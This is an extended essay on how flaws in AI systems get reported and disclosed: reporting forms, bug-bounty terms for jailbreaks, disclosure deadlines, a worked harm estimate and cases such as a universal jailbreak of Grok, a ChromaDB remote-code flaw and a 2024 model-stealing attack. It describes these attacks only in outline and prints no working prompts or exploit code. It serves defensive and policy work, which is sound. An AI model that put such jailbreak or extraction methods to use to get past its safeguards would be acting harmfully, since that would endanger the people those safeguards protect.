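*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors, makes three main recommendations for dealing with AI flaws that affect several companies at once. Finders would use a standard report and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would protect good-faith researchers and set up reporting programmes, with rewards for reporting safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who needs it and later to the public.

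The centre would send reports to the suppliers of training data, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would also set a delay before publication for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre complained that people either emailed a flaw to the developer and never heard of it again, or shamed the company on social media. He said neither approach ensured a repair.

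FLARE-AI implements the first recommendation and makes a start on the third. Its designers compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

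The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Finders wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team changed the form where the researchers got stuck.

The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual material depicting children. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the finder to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next. The finder must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

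FLARE-AI then suggests recipients based on the affected system and the type of flaw. The finder chooses among them and gets a single file in a standard format that each recipient's software can read. By default the service keeps no copy, and a finder who prefers to send the file privately can download it.

When the service launched in July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo and said it could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. For everyone else, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file to send. A finder can already save time by writing the report once, but should check that each company has received it.

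Reporting to CERT/CC is especially useful because its staff can take over some of the work. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE number, which helps companies further down the supply chain find out they have the same problem. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, now has a separate system. According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, finders who want CISA to act should use that system after 17 November 2026.

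Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also leave to future work flaws that spread through a supply chain, such as from a model to the products built on it. The chatbot with a plugin in the middle is one such case, so for now the finder still has to work out who is involved.

### The case against the current channels

Better reporting forms won't help if companies ignore reports or keep finders from talking about them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained of both problems in August 2026, partly from experience. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, has found jailbreaks in several companies' models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, including OpenAI. Both would benefit from a system that paid and credited finders more generously, but they also know the present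 one well.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful request. He used the address listed by the company's bounty programme for problems with its models. His report included screenshots with partly blacked-out instructions for making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

The company may have read the report and repaired the flaw without telling him. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say whether the jailbreak still worked afterwards. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether the company repaired the flaw or never opened the message, and has to decide what to do next without knowing whether people are still at risk.

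Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from answering reports, because a written record that they knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. They cite legal scholars' warnings and OpenAI's support, later withdrawn, for a bill to limit developers' liability. This evidence shows that developers worry about liability, but not that the worry caused anyone to ignore a report. Ignoring a report would also be legally risky, since the finder keeps a dated copy.

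People who report flaws also complain about how companies grade them. Anthropic pays for biological jailbreaks according to an internal rubric and at its "sole criteria and discretion" (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*). A company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to call a successful jailbreak minor. Gleave reports that even when his organisation, which has many contacts, reports a flaw, developers listen but dispute how serious it is and set their own timetable for repairs.

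A decent argument for keeping part of the rubric secret is that a detailed marking scheme for answers about biological weapons could show an attacker which details matter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want enough of the rubric published for an expert to judge whether a jailbreak qualifies, and want finders to be able to appeal to an independent specialist. An appeal would address the conflict of interest without making the test questions public.

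They overstate one part of their case when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving biological or chemical weapons directly to a developer. According to Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, in January 2026 the company had a public form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. Its May bounty rules also gave an email address for reporting jailbreaks of any kind. These routes gave researchers a way to report directly to Anthropic, though they may not lead to payment or a detailed reply. Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI shows how little an email address can guarantee.

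### Why vendors turn jailbreaks away

Piao and colleagues found that vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted more evidence of a security impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Five said the results were hard to reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem directly.

Google has made the fullest argument for handling jailbreaks separately from other AI flaws. It pays up to $20,000 for AI flaws, or $30,000 with bonuses, but asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google thinks repairs take long-term work, and in its policy it also argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that stopping jailbreaks completely may be impossible.

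An attack that affects only the attacker's own chatbot session can still harm people outside the conversation, as when the chatbot gives weapons advice. A security team that looks only for harm to other account holders will miss those victims. The argument that only the attacker's session is affected is fair when someone gets a chatbot to write something rude.

The point about long-term work is stronger, because bounty programmes are designed for separate faults that engineers can fix one by one. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that OpenAI applies a similar test. Its Safety Bug Bounty generally excludes jailbreaks, but may pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm if there is a specific remedy. A company that paid for every successful jailbreak could end up paying repeatedly for variations on a weakness it already knew about.

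That is a reason to limit payments, but it doesn't justify refusing to read a detailed report. If the repair takes years, the people working on it need good examples in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools but couldn't describe the technique behind a bad answer, received no acknowledgement and had no way to follow up. SecurityWeek reported that in-product reports should include the model and the context, but those details are less useful if the engineer doesn't know the attacker's method.

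Google's competitors also pay for the most dangerous jailbreaks. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed biological information past its safeguards. OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward for a similar finding to $50,000 in July. Both companies presumably think the reports are worth the money, even if partly as a way to measure their defences.

Both bounties are manageable because their targets are narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered its top prize for a single prompt that got answers to five set questions without triggering the moderation system. Google could run a similar contest without promising to fix every jailbreak. For findings outside the contest, it could provide an inbox that accepts a description of the method, and have a person reply.

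### Paid secrecy and unpaid openness

The paid programmes require finders to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's participants may say that they take part, but may not reveal any jailbreak without the company's consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.5 cover all prompts, findings and communications, and its newer programme also requires an agreement. Anthropic has a separate channel, with quite different terms, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It announced the channel alongside a draft scale for rating the severity of such jailbreaks, after restoring public access to its model Claude Fable 5.

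| | Anthropic's biological bounty | OpenAI's biological bounty | Anthropic's cyber channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top reward | $35,000 | $50,000 | None |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publishing after a repair | Only with Anthropic's consent | Restricted by the agreement | Allowed once the finder and Anthropic have coordinated the timing |
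| Telling other developers | Only with Anthropic's consent | Unclear, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Allowed |

Temporary secrecy is easy to defend, since a jailbreak that still works can help a criminal. It can also make sense to keep some prompts secret after a repair, because they may work on another company's model or on an older version that people can still use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let agreements keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but they would allow the finder to describe the work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable wait.

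A permanent ban on mentioning the finding mainly protects the company's reputation. The public learns nothing dangerous from hearing that a model had a serious jailbreak in March and the developer fixed it in April. Anthropic's terms are also lopsided, since the company can publish any data a participant submits, but the participant needs permission to publish it.

The restriction on warning other developers is even harder to justify. If a technique works on four companies' models and a contract lets the finder tell only one, users of the other three remain exposed. Anthropic promises in its ordinary disclosure policy never to restrict finders from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other companies. It should extend that promise to its biological bounty, where the potential harm is much greater.

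A dispute over Anthropic's Project Glasswing raised the same issue. The project gave about 50 organisations access to the Mythos model so that they could find flaws in important software. According to Quartz (2026), the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer argued that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. His argument about software vulnerabilities applies equally to a jailbreak that works on several models.

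On HackerOne, a company can switch off public disclosure for its programme. The finder then needs the company's agreement to publish any report, even one the company has dismissed as a duplicate or not applicable. A finder should therefore check this setting before submitting anything.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones. The US government had reportedly shut down access to Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to show it could handle reports. The timing fits this explanation, but the difference between the two subjects also matters. A company that learns how attackers find holes in software can look for the same holes in its own, but ordinary people can do very little to protect themselves when they learn that a prompt produces instructions for making a pathogen.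 That difference could justify stricter control of biological prompts, but not a ban on warning other developers.

The cyber channel is the better model for publication, but it doesn't pay. Finding a universal jailbreak can take weeks, and people who need the income may still choose a bounty and accept its restrictions. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Anthropic could spare finders this choice by paying for reports on the cyber channel's terms.

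### Whether an independent clearinghouse would help

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, similar to the centre that Longpre and his co-authors suggested. It would accept reports all year round, check who the finders are and grade each jailbreak with help from outside specialists. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a repair, it would help the finder publish, pay them a reward from a fund supplied by developers, and release statistics on how long each model's repairs took.

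Coordinated reporting would be most useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. When CERT/CC coordinated two such reports in 2025, it told five companies about a month before it told X. Telling all the companies at once would be fairer to users of the company that would otherwise be told last. A common scale for rating severity would also make it harder for one developer to dismiss as trivial a jailbreak that its competitors consider urgent.

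But the clearinghouse would have to hold a collection of working jailbreaks, some of them for models that nobody had yet fixed. A thief could get methods for attacking several leading models at once. FLARE-AI avoids this danger by keeping no reports, but an organisation that grades jailbreaks can't do that. The clearinghouse would need very strong security before it accepted its first biological jailbreak, and it should delete working prompts when it no longer needs them.

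Another difficulty is that developers would fund the rewards and help write the grading rules, which would give them some influence over an organisation that is supposed to judge them. Fixed contributions would be safer than payments tied to individual cases, because no company could then save money by arguing that a jailbreak was minor.

A clearinghouse could also delay fixes. A developer who can block a technique within hours shouldn't have to wait for a committee to grade it. The clearinghouse could send developers the technical details immediately and decide the severity and reward later.

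CERT/CC is the obvious place to start, since it already takes reports from FLARE-AI and has decades of experience dealing with rival vendors. It would need specialists to assess AI systems' answers about biology and chemistry. Carnegie Mellon notes that recent federal initiatives have called for a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. But a cybersecurity clearinghouse might leave out biological and chemical weapons, where finders now face the tightest restrictions.

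Neither CERT/CC nor a new organisation could force a developer to respond to a report. Joining would be voluntary, and the developers least interested in outside reports would have the least reason to join. The clearinghouse should therefore accept reports about any developer's models, whether or not that developer has joined, and keep the right to announce that a developer has not responded.

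## When to publish and how much detail to give

A finder should give the vendor a planned publication date in the first report. Without a deadline, the vendor can delay the fix indefinitely, but if the date is too early, criminals may read about the flaw before it is fixed. The finder also has to decide how much to reveal, since announcing that a chatbot leaked customers' data is far less dangerous than publishing the attack code that made it leak.

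### Current deadlines

Some organisations that look for flaws in other people's software publish the deadlines they set, which individual finders can borrow from. Two of these organisations tightened their rules in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) announced shorter deadlines for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, in *Policy and Disclosure*. Three days later, Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The table compares these rules with CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

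| | Days from report to publication | Extra time | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | Rare exceptions, such as some hardware flaws | 7 days |
| CERT/CC | 45 | Negotiable, for example when a technical standard has to change | Sooner, with no fixed number |
| Anthropic | 90 now; for reports sent from 1 January 2027, 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest | 14 days on request, if a fix is on its way | 7 days, with 7 more on request |
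| OpenAI | No fixed number | Case by case | May publish without the vendor's consent |

CERT/CC publishes flaws after 45 days, a rule it announced in October 2000, according to Government Technology, and still follows. It publishes whether or not a patch exists because, in its experience, people who find flaws will otherwise publish on their own to force the vendor to act. It also argues that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and that a shorter deadline "won't realistically help the problem".

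Google and Anthropic now think a shorter deadline will help. Silvanovich writes that language models have sped up the discovery and exploitation of flaws and made it more likely that several people, some of them criminals, will find the same one. Anthropic reports seeing more of this rediscovery but gives no rate. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security firm Calif recently used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and that another firm, Wiz, found it independently. If two well-meaning firms can find the same flaw, a criminal group with a similar model might find it too.

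Before changing its rules, Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often. They warned that an abrupt change would expose unfixed flaws while companies were still learning to work faster. They also expected staff to rush to fix flaws with public deadlines even when others were more severe, and thought that companies with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. In response, Silvanovich spread the cuts to the deadline over nearly 14 months. That gives vendors time to prepare, but it doesn't stop staff from putting deadlines ahead of severity, a problem that could get worse as the deadline approaches the time a normal repair takes.

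Project Zero has also stopped adding time for users to install a patch. Under its old rule, a vendor that fixed a flaw within 90 days got another 30 before Project Zero published the details. Now the publication date depends only on when Project Zero reported the flaw. If a vendor releases a patch on day 10, users have 80 days to install it, compared with 30 under the old rule, but if the vendor waits until day 85, they have only five. The new rule therefore gives fast vendors more time than the old one did, at least until the 30-day deadline arrives in 2028.

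Anthropic still waits after a patch before publishing full technical details, although the wait falls from 45 days to 30 in January. Silvanovich considers such delays pointless because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. This argument is strong when the software is open source, because anyone can read the patch. Outsiders never see the fix to a hosted chatbot, so withholding details would hide the flaw more effectively, but users don't need the delay because they have nothing to install.

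### Applying the deadlines to a live AI system

The finder of a flaw in a hosted system can usually publish soon after the company confirms the repair. CodeWall published its McKinsey findings a week after McKinsey closed the unprotected entry points, and waiting 90 days would not have made Lilli's users safer. A finder should wait longer if other companies have the same flaw. They should also ask whether the vendor has blocked the technique or only the exact prompt in the report, and repeat the test if the rules allow it.

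Project Zero has often had to exchange several messages with a vendor before they agreed that a flaw was fixed. Silvanovich notes that this is especially hard when the vendor does not ship the code to users, as with most chatbots. Project Zero will still track repairs and report when a flaw remains, but the publication date no longer depends on whether the flaw is fixed. A fixed date would suit jailbreaks too, since a developer can nearly always say that it is still improving its filters.

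Some AI flaws can't be fixed in 30 or 45 days. CERT/CC and Anthropic both allow more time when a repair requires a change to a technical standard, and a jailbreak that only retraining can stop is a similar problem. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for vendors that are "engaged and making progress". A finder could set the same condition and ask the vendor what it has done so far and what remains.

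The organisations disagree about whether a more severe flaw should have a shorter deadline. Anthropic gives high and critical flaws less time but generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw as medium gains 15 days. Silvanovich of Project Zero ignores severity, reasoning that it affects how much damage attackers can do but not how likely they are to find the flaw. An individual reporting a jailbreak is probably better off with Project Zero's approach, because arguing with the developer over severity could take weeks.

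OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if the vendor is unreachable or unlikely to act, or if publication is essential to protect people. This lets OpenAI judge each case, but it gives vendors no publication date to plan for. Few individuals have OpenAI's influence, so a finder who copied this approach would lose most of the pressure that a deadline puts on a vendor.

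Anthropic's deadlines apply to flaws it finds in other organisations' software, and generally not to flaws outsiders report to Anthropic. Anthropic would be more consistent if it accepted the same deadline for its own products as it sets for open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

### When attackers are already using the flaw

Secrecy protects people much less once criminals know about a flaw, and victims may need to check for damage. Google's policy for flaws under attack, which Project Zero follows, cuts the deadline to seven days. Anthropic also aims for seven days and keeps to that even if the maintainer considers the flaw minor, but it may add another seven if the maintainer is working on a fix.

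Someone who finds a flaw in a live AI system often can't tell whether others are exploiting it, because only the company has the logs. They can ask the company to search those logs for the technique, but an embarrassed company may not share what it finds. A working prompt on a public forum is better evidence that others are using the flaw. Project Zero may publish its own details once someone else has made a flaw public, since there is little left to protect.

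A finder and a company can also agree in advance on what would change the publication date. After working on the PHP flaws for two months, OpenAI proposed a process for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, lists the events that would prompt a review of the timetable: an attack, a leak, a public patch that reveals the flaw, or a stalled repair that puts users at greater risk. A finder could list all of these except the public patch in the first email to a chatbot's maker.

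### A worked example

The decision to publish depends on how many incidents a flaw causes each day and how long it stays unfixed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a few criminals already know about the flaw and cause 0.1 incidents a day. If the finder publishes everything, more criminals learn of it and cause 5 incidents a day, but the vendor rushes out a fix in 7 days. There are then 5 × 7 = 35 incidents before the fix.

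If the finder says nothing, the number of incidents depends on how long the vendor takes to fix the flaw. At 0.1 incidents a day, a fix after 60 days means 0.1 × 60 = 6 incidents, far fewer than the 35 from publishing. A fix after a year means 0.1 × 365 = 36.5 incidents, slightly more than from publishing. The two choices lead to the same number of incidents if the fix takes 35 ÷ 0.1 = 350 days.

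| Change to the example | Cost of publishing | Silence is worse if the fix takes longer than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 incidents | 350 days |
| The vendor fixes the flaw 2 days after publication | 10 incidents | 100 days |
| Warned users protect themselves, halving public misuse | 17.5 incidents | 175 days |
| Private misuse is 0.5 incidents a day | 35 incidents | 70 days |
| Private misuse is already 5 incidents a day | 35 incidents | 7 days |

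The last row shows why organisations hurry when an attack is under way. The row above it is roughly Google and Anthropic's case for shorter deadlines, since private misuse increases when others rediscover a flaw. But AI also helps criminals exploit what they read, which makes publication more harmful. If AI doubles both private and public misuse, the break-even point stays at 350 days.

The finder can also set a deadline and publish if the vendor misses it. With a 30-day deadline, the total is 3 incidents if the vendor fixes the flaw on the last day, and 3 + 35 = 38 if the vendor misses the deadline. For a vendor that would have taken 60 days without a deadline, setting one reduces the expected harm only if the vendor is more than 91% likely to meet it. For a vendor that would have taken a year, a likelihood above about 4% is enough. A short deadline therefore makes most sense with vendors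 that have a record of doing nothing.

The basic sum leaves out two reasons to publish. People who are warned can protect themselves by switching off a chatbot or deleting their data from it, and other companies that read the report can find the same mistake in their own products. The sum also leaves out a reason not to publish, which is that misuse may continue after the fix if people have old copies of a model. Finally, it counts all incidents equally, although a usable weapon recipe is more harmful than a rude poem.

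The sum also leaves out the effect on future reports. A finder who sets a deadline and then lets it pass will have less influence over the next vendor. The number that matters most, the rate of private misuse, is unknown because criminals don't report it. The sum helps show which assumption a disagreement rests on, but its result isn't a measurement.

### Whether publication speeds up repairs and attacks

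The example assumes that publication brings a fix within a week. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found that publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. They used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus.

That supports the idea that publicity speeds up repairs, but by much less than the example assumes. If publication made repairs two and a half times as fast, a 60-day repair would take 24 days. At 5 incidents a day, that would mean 120 incidents, compared with 6 if the finder stayed silent. At that repair speed, full publication would reduce harm only if the daily rate of misuse after publication were less than two and a half times the rate under silence. The example assumes it is 50 times. The repair figure is an average for conventional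 software from about two decades ago, and a company can often repair a hosted product within hours. Even so, a finder should not count on publicity to produce a quick fix unless the vendor is able to make one.

More recent figures suggest that many maintainers can't keep up. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, according to its public dashboard. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports (71%) and patched 629 of the flaws (12%). Some reports were recent and others may have been false alarms, so the share of real flaws that maintainers eventually fix should be higher than 12%. The dashboard can't show whether deadlines help, because it has no comparison group without deadlines.

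Anthropic has not always enforced its deadlines either. In November it still had unpublished reports of high- and critical-severity flaws that were past its 90-day limit, and it gave those maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, pointed out that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

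*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes the open-source contributor Jeremy Stanley, who described "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using AI to look for flaws. If maintainers are short of time, a tighter deadline could expose more unfixed flaws without producing more fixes. Anthropic tries to reduce maintainers' work by including a suggested patch where possible and agreeing on a pace before it sends a large batch of reports. A company that sells a chatbot has less excuse for slow fixes than a volunteer does, because it can hire people to handle the reports.

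There is less evidence on how fast criminals use what they read. Silvanovich calls zero time between patch and attack "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior" but gives no measurements. Rapid7's 2022 figure of less than a day covers only widely exploited flaws. It is sensible to assume that someone will be ready on the day of publication, but neither source helps much in estimating the number of attacks that will follow, which is necessary for the sum.

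### A vendor that never replied

ChromaDB is an open-source database that many AI applications use to look up relevant documents. The security firm HiddenLayer found that on some ChromaDB servers, an outsider could run their own code without logging in, then read the stored data and any passwords or keys the server held. Tonglet (2026), in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, lists the firm's four attempts to reach the maintainers:

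- 17 February: a report sent as the project's security page instructs
- 24 February: follow-ups to other company email addresses
- 5 March: an approach through IT-ISAC, a technology industry group that shares information about threats
- 16 April: a final attempt through every earlier channel and social media

The timeline includes no reply. HiddenLayer published on 18 May, exactly 90 days after its first report. The latest version it had checked was still vulnerable.

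HiddenLayer waited longer than the newer rules require. Anthropic's new deadline would have expired on 19 March and CERT/CC's on 3 April. HiddenLayer turned to an outside body after 16 days, close to the 15 that Anthropic will allow from January. Tonglet does not mention contacting CERT/CC, which could have tried to reach the maintainers and published its own notice.

Publication was justified because users could protect themselves. Tonglet advised them to switch to a version of the server built on different code, which did not have the flaw, or to let only trusted machines connect. The worked example doesn't fit this case well, since maintainers who have ignored four messages may not produce a fix in a week. If they never produce one, the harm depends mostly on how fast users follow the advice, so the advice is the most important part of the notice.

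The amount of detail is harder to defend. Tonglet included a demonstration video, the relevant lines of code and the settings an attacker would use. Users needed none of this to take the precautions, although the explanation would help anyone who wanted to repair their own copy. HiddenLayer could have published the affected versions and the precautions first, then explained the flaw a few weeks later. A capable attacker might have worked out the flaw from the short notice and the public code, but a delay of even a few days would have helped people who were still switching.

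Tonglet reports that HiddenLayer found 73% of the ChromaDB servers it could see on the internet were running a release from the range that includes the vulnerable feature. Some of them may have been using the safe variant of the server, so outsiders could probably attack a smaller share.

### Levels of detail

A finder has to decide how much detail to publish as well as when. They can release a little at first and more after the company fixes the flaw.

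| What the finder releases | What it allows | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of a flaw, with the product and dates | Users can ask questions or stop using the product | A reason to look there |
| The class of flaw and its consequences | Other companies can check their own products | A narrower search |
| Redacted evidence, such as success rates and partly blacked-out transcripts | Readers can judge whether the claim is plausible | Hints about the method |
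| Working code or prompts | Anyone can repeat the test or check the repair | An attack that is ready to use |
| Working code for approved reviewers only | Outsiders can verify the claim before or after the repair | Little, unless someone leaks it |

According to Willis (2025), Project Zero began a trial in 2025 in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces that the flaw exists. Anthropic's public ledger initially reveals even less, showing only a date and a hash, a string of characters that a computer derives from the details of the flaw. Nobody can read the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches. After Anthropic sends the report, it adds severity ratings, and when the deadline expires it reveals the project and the class of flaw.

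An individual can do the same with a jailbreak, to prove later that they had it by a certain date without revealing it now. They should add random text to the prompt before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the hash.

Even a vague notice can reveal too much when the flaw has not been fixed. If a finder announces that a named company's chatbot has an entry point with no login, an attacker with an AI agent may need only hours to find it. For some jailbreaks, naming the type of attack reveals nearly all of it, since a reader can then write their own prompt. A finder should therefore test a notice before publishing it, perhaps by asking a colleague who has not seen the attack to reconstruct it from the draft.

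After a repair, how much detail the finder should publish depends on the kind of flaw. The finder can usually explain a server mistake in full, because the attack no longer works there and other companies may learn from it. A jailbreak prompt might still work on a competitor's model, so it is safer to describe the technique and its success rate than to publish the prompt. The finder should never publish dangerous answers, such as weapons instructions, because people who have read them still have the information after the model is fixed.

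### Replication and defence against misuse

The scientific argument for publishing code is that other people can check the result. A claim that a jailbreak works 90% of the time is hard to test without the prompts, and a developer that disputes it can say the finder measured it badly. Security staff also need working examples to test whether their own systems are vulnerable. Lent and colleagues argue that holding code back puts defenders at a disadvantage, because criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack from a paper, while defenders are busy with other work.

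Lent and colleagues found that academic research fell short of that standard. Of the 80 papers on language security that they reviewed, 36% provided no usable code, in some cases because the link was broken or the folder was empty. Researchers generally justified their work as raising awareness, but Lent and colleagues think raising awareness requires giving defenders something they can use.

The same papers reported few precautions. None reported coordinating disclosure with a vendor, and 41 had no discussion of ethics. Only 37% mentioned that someone might misuse the work. Lent and colleagues could count only what the papers reported, so they may have missed disclosures that the papers left out.

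The choice of targets partly explains why papers didn't report whether the researchers had notified anyone. Many of the papers attacked models the researchers had trained themselves, or older open models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which Google and Meta released in 2018 and 2019. Lent and colleagues point out that Google and Meta still distribute the older models and could have been useful contacts, and that papers on newer commercial models also left this information out.

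The survey is a weak guide to how people who attack chatbots behave today. Its search terms covered attacks such as planting a hidden trigger in a model or reconstructing its training data, but not jailbreaks or prompt injection. It also left out papers that had not gone through peer review, where many attacks first appear. It does show that peer reviewers regularly accepted attack papers without asking whether anyone had warned the people affected.

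Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers give vendors 60 to 90 days' notice before publishing and state in the paper that they did. They also recommend releasing code when appropriate and explaining the decision to withhold it when it isn't. Academics can often give that much notice without delaying publication, because peer review takes months anyway.

Defenders have less need for finished attack code now that AI can write much of it for them. AI helps skilled attackers in the same way, so withholding code also delays them less. Publishing a ready-made attack probably makes the most difference to the least skilled people, including those who wouldn't have bothered to rebuild it. This favours publishing enough detail for a competent engineer to write a test, and waiting until the flaw is fixed to release anything that works when pasted in.

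### Advance notice in the 2024 model-stealing paper

An older case shows that researchers can withhold a result and still let others check their method. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary queries to learn facts that developers had kept secret about their commercial models. One was a model's width (the number of values it uses internally to represent text at each step), which often indicates its size. The team also extracted the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

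The researchers told every service they knew to be vulnerable about the attack, as well as several popular services that were not, in case a variation worked there. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting the final layers, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive.

The team then published the method and the widths of ada and babbage, which were 1,024 and 2,048. It had also found the width of the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo but withheld it at OpenAI's request. This protected OpenAI's trade secret more than it protected users, and readers lost little because they could test the method on open models whose widths are public. On five of six such models, the attack's result was within one of the true width. On the sixth, it gave 757 instead of 768, and the team showed that this model effectively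 used only 757 of its values.

Other researchers may struggle to get the same cooperation. Most of the authors worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, so they had colleagues at both of the main companies affected. Someone without those contacts who asked OpenAI for permission to extract part of a model might have waited a long time for an answer. But they could still copy the team's other steps, such as telling companies that might be vulnerable to a variation, deleting what they took and demonstrating the method on something public.

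### Giving reviewers restricted access

When publishing an attack in full is too dangerous and redacted evidence is unconvincing, a finder can show the working attack to a few people who can verify it. Security organisations already do something similar before they publish. CERT/CC, for example, shares details with anyone it trusts who can help with a solution, often including vendors whose products are not vulnerable.

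OpenAI's proposed process goes further by matching the detail to what each participant needs to do. According to Zorz, a participant might receive only the traces that an attack leaves in network logs, or working attack code. The choice depends on whether an organisation can protect others, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep the details secret. The software's maintainers have the final say. For a jailbreak, a rival developer would need the technique to test its own model, while a hospital that uses a chatbot might need only a warning and a way to switch off the risky feature.

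Restricting access lets whoever chooses the reviewers exclude critics, and it leaves organisations outside the group exposed while their competitors prepare. Every extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. OpenAI tries to make the selection fairer by applying the same criteria to comparable organisations, though maintainers could still apply them badly.

Academic reviewers can also have divided loyalties. Lent and colleagues discuss one of Kohno's security dilemmas, in which a company researcher reviews an anonymous paper and learns of a severe flaw in software their employer supports. Reporting it would protect users but break the confidentiality of peer review. Lent and colleagues suggest that the authors could have spared the reviewer this choice by planning from the start to notify the vendor.

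If a jailbreak is disputed, the finder could give the prompts to two specialists who work for neither the finder nor the developer, and ask each to run the same number of attempts on the same version of the model. The specialists could then publish their success rates without the prompts. Readers would have to trust the specialists, but that is easier than trusting a finder who is selling a product or a developer protecting its reputation.

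## Whether to name the company

After deciding when to publish and how much detail to include, a finder still has to decide whether to name the company. Google's Project Zero names vendors before it describes their flaws. The German consultants who got into a large organisation's AI assistant described the flaws but didn't name the organisation.

| Option | Example | Who it helps most | Main drawback |
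|---|---|---|---|
| Name at once, without details | Project Zero's notices within a week of a report | Companies that build on the flawed product | Attackers learn where to look |
| Name after a fix | CodeWall's post about McKinsey | People whose data was at risk | Users get no warning if the fix never comes |
| Name only vendors that don't respond | HiddenLayer's notice about ChromaDB, after four unanswered messages | Users of neglected products | A vendor can avoid being named by sending an empty reply |
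| Publish totals without names | Anthropic's running count of flaws in open-source projects | Researchers and policymakers | Nobody can tell whether their own supplier is affected |
| Never name | The German consultants' post | The company | Users can't protect themselves or ask questions |

Finders can combine these options, as Anthropic does by publishing totals first and adding names later. For most live AI products, the best default is to name the product after the fix, or at the deadline if no fix has come. A fix usually makes the name less useful to attackers, and by the deadline the vendor has had a fair chance to produce one.

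### Whose name to use

The best-known company involved is often the wrong one to name. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports on dozens of flaws that the firm Alt Security found in software built around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 but gave it to an independent foundation in December 2025. Alt Security reported no breach of Anthropic's systems, and its co-founder Noa Hen said the flaws came mainly from how other developers used the standard.

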